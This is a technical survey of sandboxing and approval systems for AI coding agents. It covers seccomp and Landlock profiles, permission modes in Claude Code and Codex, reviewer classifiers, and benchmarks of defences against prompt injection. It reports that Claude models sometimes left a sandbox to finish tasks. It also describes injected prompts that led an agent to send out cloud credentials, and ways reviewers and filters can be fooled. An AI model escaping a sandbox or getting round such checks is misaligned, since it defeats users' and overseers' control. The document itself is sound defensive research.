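Suppose the agent writes a script that installs the project's packages and then runs its tests. Under Sandlock, the run could go as follows:

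1. The harness lists the directories that the script may use and names the package registry as the only permitted host. Sandlock applies the kernel rules and holds the script back until the supervisor is ready.
2. The script runs `npm install`. The supervisor connects it to the registry and refuses any other destination.
3. The script calls `execve` to start the test runner. The supervisor pauses the call, freezes anything that could change the command line in the meantime, and passes the command line to a short function that the harness's developer wrote.
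4. The function recognises the test runner, replaces the list of permitted hosts with an empty one and lets the call continue.
5. The tests run without network access, and so does everything else for the rest of the script.

The developer might have to keep the machine's own address on the list for tests that start a local server. A careful harness would end any process left over from the install, since an open connection may outlast the rule that allowed it. Write access to `node_modules` is harder to withdraw, because denying the path would also stop the tests from reading the packages there. Sandlock's copy-on-write feature offers a way around this by capturing a command's file changes in a separate layer, so the harness can discard them afterwards.

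The rules have to change during the run only because one script runs both steps. If the agent requests `npm install` and `npm test` separately, the harness can start each in its own sandbox with its own fixed rules, and nothing has to detect when installation ends and testing begins.

OpenAI does something similar on a larger scale in the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase can use the network and the user's secrets to install dependencies. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. This is simple and hard to subvert, but an agent that needs another package halfway through its work cannot download it unless the user has enabled internet access for the agent phase.

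### Why a command's name is only a signal

The supervisor recognises the new phase by the command's name. A malicious package could therefore keep the install's permissions by running its code during the install, without starting anything that looks like a test runner.

A missing or mistimed signal does limited damage because the signal can only remove permissions. If it never comes, the package still has access only to the listed directories and the registry, as it would under a single fixed policy for the whole script. If it comes at the wrong moment, a legitimate command may fail. Matching names becomes dangerous when a match grants a permission, because any program that can adopt the name, or that the named program can start, gets the permission too. Many users of coding agents have written rules that grant permissions by name.

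### What Sandlock costs and how little testing it has had

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. The start-up figures are medians of 20 runs, and the figures for Redis, an in-memory database, are medians of five.

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and finish `/bin/echo` | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 260 ms |
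| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 24% fewer than with no sandbox |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 24% fewer than with no sandbox |
| Round trip for a 256-byte message | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds | 19 microseconds |

The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it shows that these rules add almost no overhead once a program is running. In the last row, supervising each message adds about 35 microseconds. Docker avoids this delay because established connections stay in the kernel.

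Sandlock's 5 ms start-up delay matters more, because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. Over sixty commands, Sandlock would add about 0.3 seconds, while starting a new Docker container for each command would add about 16 seconds. A harness can avoid most of Docker's delay by keeping one container for the whole task, but every command then runs under the same limits.

Wang and Zheng ran ten short cases to check that the rules worked. Sandlock refused reads and writes outside the permitted directories and allowed those inside. It refused a connection to an unlisted host and allowed one to a listed host. It also enforced limits on private data, processes and memory. All ten results matched the policy, but the developers chose the cases, and nobody tried to break the sandbox.

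The compatibility test was just as small. `python3`, `make`, `node` and `pytest` ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories, and Python could load compiled extensions. Wang and Zheng leave a systematic study to future work. They also did not run an agent on tasks under Sandlock, so there is no task success rate to compare with AgentBouncer's.

### The fixed limits in widely used agents

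Claude Code, Codex, the code editor Cursor and NVIDIA's OpenShell all put fixed limits on an agent's commands and let a person or system outside the agent decide at least some of the remaining cases. Unlike the others, OpenShell is a runtime for confining agents, including those from other companies.

With Claude Code's sandbox on, a command can write to the working directory and a temporary directory, and can reach the network only through the proxy. It can read almost the whole machine, including credential files that the user has not specifically protected, so the network limits have to stop it from sending those files out. Anthropic also blocks writes to certain files inside the working directory, such as Claude Code's own settings and Git's hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically), because a command that could edit them could give itself more access later. Approval cannot lift this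 protection for an individual file.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless another setting makes it exit. By default, Sandlock does not run commands if it can't sandbox them, which is safer for a security feature.

Codex runs local commands in a sandbox by default. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap and seccomp, allows writes only in the workspace and blocks network access. It makes `.git` and its own configuration directory read-only, even inside the workspace. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (2026), an independent technical guide, reports that the seccomp filter blocks network calls but allows local sockets, which basic shell operations need.

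According to NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench*, Cursor relies on Landlock, seccomp and AppArmor, which require host support that containers may not provide. Cursor's agent runs commands automatically inside the sandbox, without network access.

OpenShell is the closest to Sandlock. According to *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026), a small process next to the agent uses Landlock to limit which file paths the agent can reach. It also uses seccomp to intercept every socket call and forwards the call to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor checks the request against the user's policy, adds any credentials and opens the connection itself. An outer barrier blocks every network route except the one to the supervisor, so a program that got past the interception would still have no other route to the network.

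### How OpenShell's filter grew

Until April 2026, OpenShell's seccomp filter restricted only certain socket types and allowed every other system call. On 2 April, the project merged *fix(sandbox): harden seccomp filter to block dangerous syscalls* (johntmyers, 2026), which extended the filter to nine more calls.

The filter now always blocks six of these calls: `memfd_create`, `ptrace`, `bpf`, `process_vm_readv`, `io_uring_setup` and `mount`. It blocks `execveat`, `unshare` and `seccomp` only with certain options. Some of the nine could start programs that Landlock's path rules don't cover, and others could read or alter other processes' memory. The rest include `bpf` and `io_uring_setup`, which expose parts of the kernel with a long history of vulnerabilities, and `unshare`, whose option to create a new user namespace can help a program gain privileges.

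The change shows why the parts of a combined design have to fit together. Landlock's file rules were sound, but the old filter allowed calls that could get around them. The new filter is still a deny-list, although the Linux man-pages recommend an allow-list. It also blocks the `seccomp` option that installs a new filter, so an agent inside OpenShell may be unable to set up part of its own sandbox.

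### How an agent gets an exception

A running process cannot remove its seccomp filter or Landlock rules, so if a command needs more access, the harness usually has to run it again with wider limits. Network access is more flexible, because a proxy outside the sandbox can hold a connection while someone decides whether to allow it.

Claude Code uses both methods. When a command tries to reach a new host, the connection can wait at the proxy for an answer. When a command fails for another reason, such as a write outside the permitted directories, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The user's permission mode determines who answers:

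| Permission mode | Who decides on a retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | The user |
| Auto | A separate classifier model |
| Don't ask | Nobody, because Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody, because the command simply runs |

The retry gives a command the user's full access, even if it needed only one more directory. Where possible, Anthropic recommends adding the directory to the sandbox's list instead, a change that takes effect from the next command.

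Auto mode controls access to hosts more precisely. Claude names the hosts that a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and the permission ends when the command does. `npm install` can therefore reach the registry, but the `npm test` that follows cannot. Wang and Zheng wanted this result, and auto mode achieves it without a supervisor that has to recognise the test runner.

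Codex users can approve an action once or for the whole session, and they can switch sandbox modes partway through. They can also hand approvals to a second agent, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, that reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. For its own employees, OpenAI (2026) adds requirements that they cannot override, such as a ban on running Codex without a sandbox. Cursor asks the user to approve network requests and writes outside the workspace. In OpenShell, the user supplies the policy and the supervisor applies it to each network request, but giving the agent access to more files requires a new sandbox.

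The automatic reviewers receive different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool outputs because they are where injected instructions usually arrive, and it removes the agent's own text so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Codex's reviewer usually receives relevant tool outputs as well, and it can look up missing facts. This gives it more context but also gives attackers more ways to influence it.

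### After a refusal

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have sometimes left a sandbox to finish a task. When a reviewer refuses an action, Claude Code and Codex therefore give the agent the reason, as ActPlane does, and tell it to find a safer approach without working around the refusal. Codex also tells the agent to stop and ask the user if no safer approach exists.

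Repeated refusals stop the agent. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the process if no user is present. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of one refused action, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse it.

OpenShell's supervisor has a simpler task because it checks requests against a written policy. It opens only connections the policy permits.

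### People as supervisors

The approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts rose from about 93% in May 2026 to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

To test whether people also approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and asked each to approve one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused, while auto mode's classifier blocked the command in 937 cases (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

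The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product. These facts less easily explain the decline during a session. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes a similar pattern among Cursor users, who stop inspecting commands carefully as approvals accumulate. The problem gets worse when they run several agents at once. People do seem to pay attention to rarer, more substantial questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

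Users also write standing rules to avoid prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands. Many of these rules covered a whole interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* gives similar examples, including the seemingly harmless search tool `find`, and says that Cursor built a sandbox instead of a more detailed command list.

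These rules grant permissions by name. In Claude Code, a matching rule also allows a retry outside the sandbox without a prompt, but auto mode ignores the broadest rules.

### How much the fixed limits save

The best argument for the combination is that fixed limits leave far fewer decisions to make. Anthropic's 84% cut in permission prompts came from such limits, and Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Trębacz and colleagues give a fuller breakdown from OpenAI's own use of Codex in April 2026:

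| Outcome | Actions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent asked the user | 3 |

Without the reviewer, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. The sandbox had already prevented most of the possible interruptions. The breakdown does not show how many of the reviewer's 713 approvals were mistakes. In synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection and 90.3% of those that went further than the user wanted.

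Anthropic's classifier had a similar weakness at launch. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

An outside comparison suggests that combining review with a sandbox reduces harm. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 prompt injection attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The success rate was 19.03% with neither a sandbox nor review, and 5.83% with both. Many of the tasks took place in a web browser, where limits on shell commands help little, so the reviewer probably accounts for much of the difference. None of the attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test provides little evidence about auto mode itself.

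### When the supervisor can remove the limits

Sandlock's supervisor can tighten the kernel's rules but cannot loosen them, so a mistaken approval can do only as much harm as those rules permit. Claude Code and Codex can run an approved command outside the sandbox, where the fixed rules no longer limit the harm from a mistaken approval. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead to such a mistake in Claude Code.

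Anthropic ran the whole first version of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, and no outside process could grant an exception. It later moved the agent's loop out because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, but the code the agent runs stayed inside. Claude Code users can get part of the same protection with a strict mode that prevents the agent from retrying commands outside the sandbox.

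Fixed rules and a supervisor are both necessary, and one incident shows why a supervisor alone is not enough. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a reviewer that relies on the user's intent had no basis for blocking it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack.

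In the other incident, an outside researcher showed that files could leave Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service, which was on the list of permitted destinations because the product cannot work without it. A fixed list could not distinguish requests to the user's account from requests to an attacker's. Anthropic solved this with a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's credential.

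That failure was in a proxy that Anthropic wrote itself. Across its products, the standard components, including seccomp and the virtual-machine software, held up. This supports Wang and Zheng's principle of giving the kernel as much of the work as possible, but it is also reason for caution about Sandlock, which is about 7,000 lines of new code.

NVIDIA recommends that a company's policy block writes to configuration files and other sensitive paths even if the user approves them, and allow other writes outside the workspace only with the user's approval. Claude Code already protects certain files this way, but only from commands that run inside its sandbox.

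## What large libraries demand of a profile

Wang and Zheng's division of labour depends on someone writing the kernel's rules, including the seccomp-BPF profile, before the agent starts. A process needs every call that its own code makes, plus every call that its interpreter and libraries make. If *S(x)* is the set of calls that component *x* can make, the profile has to contain

*S(program) ∪ S(interpreter) ∪ S(library 1) ∪ … ∪ S(library n)*

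The profile for an agent's shell must also contain this union for every program the shell starts.

Even trivial programs need dozens of system calls. *sysfilter* (DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 30,000 programs from the Linux distribution Debian. The command `/bin/false`, which only reports failure, can make 40 different calls because the code that loads its libraries needs them. The median program can make 90 and the largest 215, out of the 347 available in Linux at the time.

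An agent can also add to the union of system calls that the profile must allow halfway through a task. Suppose it installs NumPy, a numerical library for Python. Python loads the package's compiled code into its own process, and that code loads OpenBLAS, a matrix arithmetic library that starts several threads. If the profile omits a call that OpenBLAS uses, the harness has to run the command again under a wider profile.

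### Recording a run

The simplest way to write a profile is to run the program and record its system calls. Kubernetes demonstrates this with a profile that allows and logs every call. The profile's author then turns the call numbers in the system log into an allow-list. Kubernetes warns that the log probably won't contain every call the program uses.

Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues (2020), in *Confine*, give three examples from the web server Nginx:

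- Nginx calls `unlink` to delete old files from its cache, but only when the cache is full. A longer recording would not help unless the test requested enough different files to fill it.
- It calls `lstat` only to list the contents of a directory, which usually happens when a visitor types the directory's address by hand.
- It calls `getsockopt` and `getsockname` only when an administrator replaces the running server with a new version without dropping connections.

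A profile recorded from ordinary web traffic would block all four calls. The server would pass its tests but fail weeks later, when the cache filled up.

### Analysing the code

The alternative is to read the program's code and work out which calls it could ever make. DeMarinis and colleagues' tool, sysfilter, does this with compiled programs:

1. It finds the libraries named in the program's file, then the libraries that those need.
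2. It starts where execution begins and follows every direct call from one function to another.
3. It allows for calls made through pointers, whose targets are hard to predict. It includes every function whose address the program stores somewhere, unless only unreachable code stores it.
4. At each instruction that makes a system call, it works out which call number the program has just loaded.

This method overestimates which system calls a program needs. For example, sysfilter found that 37.5% of the Debian programs could reach `mount`, which Docker's default profile blocks. Most of those programs presumably never mount anything.

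In return, the resulting profiles rarely break programs. DeMarinis and colleagues applied them to 411 programs and ran about 38,500 tests without a failure. They left out tests that ran arbitrary outside programs, such as shell scripts, though agents routinely run such programs.

To analyse a whole container, Confine records which programs start in the first 30 seconds, then analyses the code of each program and its libraries. It removed at least 100 of 326 system calls for each of 150 Docker images, and at least 145 for about half of them. The profiles blocked access to 51 known kernel vulnerabilities beyond the 25 that Docker's default already covered. Of the 150 containers, 146 ran correctly.

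The two methods give very different lists for the same program. For Nginx, an earlier study found 76 calls by recording, sysfilter found 128 and Confine found 160. Confine's figure is the highest partly because it covers every program in the container. Nginx probably needs between 76 and 128 calls, but neither method gives the exact number.

### Libraries loaded by name, and interpreters

Code analysis is weakest where a program chooses a library while it runs. The program passes the library's name to `dlopen`, and that name may come from a configuration file or user input. DeMarinis and colleagues could work out the name in only about 37% of cases. For `execve`, which starts another program, they could work out which program in about 30% of cases.

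Libraries loaded by name are a minor problem for most traditional software. Ghavamnia and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 3% of programs and 2% of libraries loaded other libraries this way, all during startup. Confine can therefore find such libraries by checking what a process has loaded. But Python loads a package's compiled code when a script imports it, which may be an hour into an agent's task. In an agent's container, Confine's 30 seconds might cover only the harness and a shell. Ghavamnia and colleagues expect an administrator to repeat the analysis whenever the container needs a new program.

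Repeating the analysis need not take long, since sysfilter analysed half of the programs in about 30 seconds each and 90% of them within 200 seconds. An agent could wait that long for a large installation, but not for every small one. The harness would also have to trust the analysis of a package that might be malicious, and such a package can get any system call onto the allowlist by including code that makes that call.

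Interpreters make the lists of allowed calls even longer. Confine analyses only the interpreter, which treats the script as data, so the result is the same whether the script prints a greeting or runs a web shop. For the official container of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, Confine removed 150 calls and left 176. DeMarinis and colleagues say that sysfilter is not meant for interpreters or for programs that run arbitrary scripts, and an agent's shell fits both descriptions.

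*Making (Only) the Right Calls* (Lei and Shue, 2025) objects that earlier filters for PHP, the language behind most websites, permit every system call that an application might make anywhere in its code. It proposes filters that depend on the application's current state. This is feasible for PHP because a website's code exists before anyone writes the filter, but an agent writes new scripts as it works.

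However, the growth has a limit, because few programs use the most dangerous calls. In the Debian study, 0.42% of programs could reach `ptrace`, 0.17% `perf_event_open` and 0.12% `bpf`. Even a very broad profile for an agent could block these three and break little besides debugging and performance tools. Docker's default already blocks the last two, so a custom profile for a general-purpose agent may not improve on it much.

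### Combining the two methods

Later tools mostly combine recording and analysis. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020) uses code analysis to build a list of allowed calls and can then refine it by running the program. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) also starts with a list that is too long, then checks the doubtful calls at run time. According to the survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), another combined tool, Prof-gen, produced profiles 20.2% more compact than Confine's and blocked 36.4% more of the calls linked to known vulnerabilities.

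Each method has also improved separately. *B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 557 Debian programs and found an average of 43 calls per program, where two earlier tools found 95 and 271. On a set of popular applications, B-Side scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and surplus calls, while the earlier tools scored 0.53 and 0.31. This suggests that the older tools listed many calls the programs don't need. *BEACON* (2025) improves recording by running containers in many emulated environments, since the calls that Nginx and Redis make vary with their settings and workload.

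Asking a language model to write the profile directly seems unwise. In the usability study *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), one participant asked ChatGPT for a seccomp policy and trusted the result, although it allowed the program to start other programs, which it didn't need to do. Anyone who knows system calls well enough to catch such errors could probably write the policy themselves.

### Profiles from model-written tests

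A language model can help more safely by writing the tests that are run while a program's system calls are recorded. Vo and Liljestrand's 2026 poster, *AI-assisted sandboxing container policy generation*, describes a system in which a model reads a program's official documentation and lists the program's features. For each feature, the model writes scenarios that include errors, simultaneous users and large amounts of data, then turns them into test scripts. The system tries up to three times to repair each faulty script, runs the working ones and builds the profile from the recorded calls and a risk score.

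| Container | Tests written | Calls allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, a database | 439 | 155 | 24 of 25 |
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | 351 | 138 | 24 of 25 |
| Memcached, an in-memory data store | 489 | 63 | 20 of 20 |

Confine's profile for PostgreSQL allowed 193 system calls. Confine failed altogether on Elasticsearch, which makes system calls through a Java feature that Confine's analysis did not cover. Recording a program's system calls as it runs captures these calls without special treatment.

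The attack figures are encouraging but narrow. The tests used patterns from known vulnerabilities, and Vo and Liljestrand also restricted the containers' capabilities, so the results can't be attributed to the system-call list alone. PostgreSQL's profile has 92 more calls than Memcached's but let through only one attack, which suggests that the choice of allowed calls matters more than their number.

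The poster gives no figures for broken features. Vo and Liljestrand plan to check for them by running 20% of the tests under the finished profile. If they also used those tests to create the profile, the tests will pass even if the profile omits a system call that another workload needs.

A database is much easier to profile than an agent. It is one program with a manual, and its administrator can test it before deployment. PostgreSQL had 16 groups of features to cover. A coding agent has no such manual, because its features include those of every compiler, test runner and package that a task might involve. A profile recorded from last month's tasks may lack a system call that a library first used today makes at start-up.

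Even for databases, Vo and Liljestrand supplement the profile with a monitor that compares risky calls and unusual sequences with the recorded behaviour. A language model assesses any that do not match.

### Servers that need fewer calls once started

Many servers do their most sensitive work at startup, when they read their settings, open network ports and start worker processes. They then spend months answering requests. In *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction*, Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues (2020) install a second, tighter filter when a server begins answering requests.

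| Server | Calls needed at start-up | Calls needed while serving | Can the filter refuse `execve` while serving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 104 | 97 | Yes |
| Apache | 94 | 79 | Yes |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 76 | No |
| Bind | 99 | 85 | Yes |
| Memcached | 99 | 84 | Yes |
| Redis | 90 | 82 | No |

The lists shrink only a little, but the calls removed are often the ones attackers want. For Apache, a filter covering the server's whole lifetime stopped 1,097 of 1,726 sample attack payloads, and the filter for the serving phase stopped 1,466. Lighttpd and Redis keep `execve` only because of an option that is off by default.

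In this system, an expert has to identify the function where each server starts serving. The tool then analyses the source code, which took three minutes for the simplest servers and more than nine hours for Bind. SysPart (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and Göktaş, 2023) works on compiled programs and finds the serving phase automatically. A later version of *Confine* also creates a separate profile for a container's main program and applies it as that program launches.

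An agent's harness also starts up and then enters a loop, but each round may start new programs, so the agent needs `execve` until the task ends. Its needs can also grow at any point, since it may install a package in the last minute of the task.

A task can still have phases, such as installation followed by tests, but in the traced JavaScript task these two steps make mostly the same system calls. They differ mainly in which hosts and directories they need, which a list of call numbers cannot express. Phase-specific filters look more useful for individual programs that an agent leaves running, such as a database for its tests, than for the agent itself.

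### When an update breaks the profile

A library update can stop a profile from working even when the program hasn't changed. In August 2021, version 2.34 of glibc, the most widely used C library on Linux, began to create threads and some child processes with `clone3`, a newer form of `clone`. If `clone3` failed with the error "not implemented", as it does on older kernels, glibc used `clone` instead. Docker's profile did not list `clone3`, so the call failed with "not permitted". glibc did not try `clone` after that error, so programs in containers with the new glibc could not start threads on machines with older versions of Docker.

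Docker could not simply allow `clone3`, because the call can create namespaces and receives its options through a pointer, so a filter cannot check them. In October 2021, Docker 20.10.10 changed the error for `clone3` to "not implemented" in containers without the relevant privilege. Programs then worked again because glibc fell back to `clone`, whose options a filter can check.

The choice of error code is therefore part of the policy. "Not permitted" is the right error for a call the author considered and rejected. For a call that did not exist when the author wrote the profile, "not implemented" is usually better, because libraries tend to have a fallback for older kernels. runc, the program Docker normally uses to start containers, now returns "not implemented" for calls numbered higher than any in the profile. That rule would not have covered `clone3`, because Docker's profile already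 listed calls with higher numbers.

Numerical libraries, debuggers, browsers and graphics drivers have caused similar trouble:

| Software | Symptom | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBLAS, used by NumPy | "pthread_create failed", followed by "Operation not permitted" | The profile refuses `clone3` | Update Docker so that the call returns "not implemented" |
| Open MPI, which divides calculations among processes | Repeated read errors with error number 1 | The profile refuses `process_vm_readv`, which copies data directly between processes | Turn off direct copying in Open MPI and accept slower transfers |
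| The debugger GDB | A warning that it cannot disable address randomisation | The profile refuses one option of `personality` | Allow that option, or tell GDB to leave randomisation on |
| The browser Chromium | It exits with "No usable sandbox!" | The profile refuses the namespaces that Chromium uses to confine web pages | Allow those namespace calls in a separate container for the browser |
| The graphics library Mesa, inside the virtual-machine program QEMU | The virtual machine stops at once | The filter killed QEMU when Mesa called `sched_setaffinity` to choose a processor for a thread | Return an error, as QEMU has done since 2019, so that Mesa carries on without the setting |

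The repair for Mesa barely weakens the profile, because the call still fails, but the one for Chromium reopens namespace calls of the kind that OpenShell blocks. Many people instead start Chromium with its own sandbox turned off, which keeps the container's profile intact but removes a layer of protection against hostile web pages. An agent that tests websites needs one of these two workarounds. OpenShell also blocks `ptrace`, so a debugger like GDB cannot control a program there.

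Error messages matter more when a language model reads them. The OpenBLAS message also prints the limit on the number of processes, which is unrelated to the fault. An agent could easily spend several steps trying to raise that limit. If the harness can identify the call that the filter refused, it can report this directly to the agent, much as ActPlane returns explanations for its refusals.

According to the Kubernetes documentation, some programs fail even under the default profile. Administrators can then run the program without a filter, turn the default off on certain machines, or write a custom profile, which is the only option that keeps the protection. The documentation also recommends trying the default profile on a few machines before applying it everywhere, which is good advice for agents too.

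### The missing measurement

The best evidence would be a complete record of the system calls that agents make across many tasks, including package installation. Researchers could then plot the number of different calls against the number of tasks. A narrow fixed profile for agents would be practical if the curve levelled off well below the number that Docker allows, but not if each new batch of tasks kept adding calls. Nobody appears to have published such a record, although three projects from 2026 come close.

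King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions of about 3,500 events each. They chose 15 kinds of event in advance, so their data cannot include a call that nobody expected. They found that typical harmless and malicious sessions made very similar system calls, and that the two groups differed at the extremes. Even a perfect list of calls would therefore be a poor way to recognise an attack on files or credentials.

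The counts of AgentBouncer's decisions by Joos and Pradel omit the memory and scheduling calls that cause trouble with numerical and graphics libraries.

In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded a wider range of calls while agents worked on 77 tasks, three times each with three models. They excluded frequent calls that do not name a file, host or program, such as those for memory and synchronisation, and started recording only after the tasks' dependencies had been installed.

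Their results do show how much an agent's behaviour varies. They scored the similarity of runs by the commands, files and hosts involved, where 1 means the same resources in the same proportions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task scored 0.60 on average. Another model solved one task three times, using the download tool `curl` 32 times in one run and never in the other two. A profile recorded from either of those two runs would not have covered `curl`. It might still have worked, because different commands often make the same system calls, but checking this would require a full recording.

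## How much work strict rules block and how much harm loose rules allow

A useful test of a sandbox has to measure both the attacks it stops and the work it blocks. The fullest such test for coding agents is Joos and Pradel's evaluation of AgentBouncer, which includes a trial of fixed rules without a model to judge the remaining requests. The fixed rules did very badly in this trial, but they lacked a permission that almost every coding sandbox grants.

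### How Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer

The harmful actions came from RedCode-Exec, a public collection of risky code. Joos and Pradel dropped the categories they could not turn into real attacks on a system, which left 17 of 25. They used five variations of each remaining category, for a total of 85 attack goals. They then delivered each goal by the four routes (task text, planted script, malicious tool and repository code), which made 340 attacks.

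Each attack was paired with a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with tests that the agent never sees. The agent tried to fix the issue while exposed to the attacker's material, which was meant to make it run the harmful code. Everything ran in isolated containers with decoy files and simulated attacker servers.

The agent was mini-swe-agent, a simple open-source agent that can run any shell command. Both the agent and AgentBouncer's judge used GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Each run was limited to 40 rounds and $2. Joos and Pradel assessed attacks by their effects and repairs by the hidden tests. They also counted the harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence.

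They compared AgentBouncer with an unprotected agent and five other defences:

- AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each tool call.
- Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, checks the initial prompt in one version and every tool call in another.
- Drift has a model plan the task and then checks each tool call against the plan.
- AgentSentinel watches what commands do, asks a model whether each event is safe, and kills the process if it is not.

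| Defence | Attack success rate | Task success rate without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% | – |
| Drift | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard on each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
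| AgentBouncer's preset rules alone | 0.00% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

AgentBouncer stopped most attacks with no measurable loss of work. Drift missed every attack on three of the four routes, because those attacks left nothing in the plan or tool calls that it could detect as a deviation. AgentSentinel could detect the effects, but it acted only after an event had occurred. In 24 attacks it killed the process but the full damage still occurred, and in 37 more it stopped the attack only after part of the effect had occurred.

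The comparison with these rival systems is less certain than the figures for AgentBouncer. Joos and Pradel had to adapt Drift, which was designed for agents with a small set of predefined tools, and AgentSpec, whose rules were written for an agent that works mainly in Python. They also tested only one agent.

### The preset rules on their own

To measure what the judge contributes, Joos and Pradel ran AgentBouncer without it. AgentBouncer kept its 60 preset permissions and refused everything they did not cover. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 7 of the 85 tasks. Of the harmless tool calls, 45.71% triggered at least one refusal and 13.91% failed.

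Even seven overstates the agent's success, because SWE-bench scores the submitted patch, and in a few cases the agent produced a patch without writing to the repository. The agent's success rate would be zero if only runs in which it changed the source code counted.

This happened because the preset rules did not let the agent write to its own repository. AgentBouncer blocked every attempt to edit a file or save the final patch. Ordinary coding sandboxes, including those in Claude Code and Codex, let commands write in the working directory. The trial therefore measures the first stage of a system that relies on a judge for the rest, and it provides little evidence about a fixed policy tuned for coding.

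AgentBouncer puts the missing permission in the judge's instructions, which name the task's workspace directory and tell the judge to allow access to files in it. This guideline is the same for every task in the test, so one more preset record could have expressed most of it. There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to the judge, since a blanket permission would also let a malicious tool destroy the user's uncommitted work. But that concern applies to only one directory and doesn't explain the fall in task success from 73% to 8%.

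The trial also shows that the share of failed tool calls is a poor measure of lost work. Almost twice as many harmless calls failed under AgentSpec as under the preset rules, yet its agent solved 54 tasks, compared with seven under the preset rules, because only AgentSpec still let the agent edit files.

Joos and Pradel conclude that the writer of a static policy cannot anticipate what open-ended tasks will need, although they accept that such a policy may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. Their `~/.bashrc` example supports their conclusion better than the trial does.

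### The comparison that is missing

A fair test would run the same attacks and tasks under a fixed policy designed for coding. The agent could write to the project and a temporary directory, read but not change system files, and connect only to a package registry, with no access to credentials. A second run would add AgentBouncer under the same limits, to show how much the judge helps. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

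Many of these 340 attacks target files outside the project, such as system password files, cloud credentials and `~/.bashrc`. A fixed policy would probably stop these with its file limits, including the five attacks on `~/.bashrc` that got past AgentBouncer's judge, and stop most of the data theft with its network limits. It would still allow damage to the project itself and reads of system files that seem harmless, but AgentBouncer also failed on some reads of this kind. A good fixed policy could plausibly do as well as AgentBouncer on these attacks.

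The tasks would favour the fixed policy too. SWE-bench's containers come with the project's dependencies installed, so an agent fixing an issue there seldom needs the network or anything outside the repository. A fair test would need more varied tasks, including some that install packages, change the user's settings or upload results.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work agents lose under fixed limits but ran no attacks, so it doesn't show how much harm looser rules allow. It tested 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times each. Under the strictest policy, Linux made the file system read-only outside a small workspace, a proxy allowed connections only to listed hosts, and the agent had no administrator rights.

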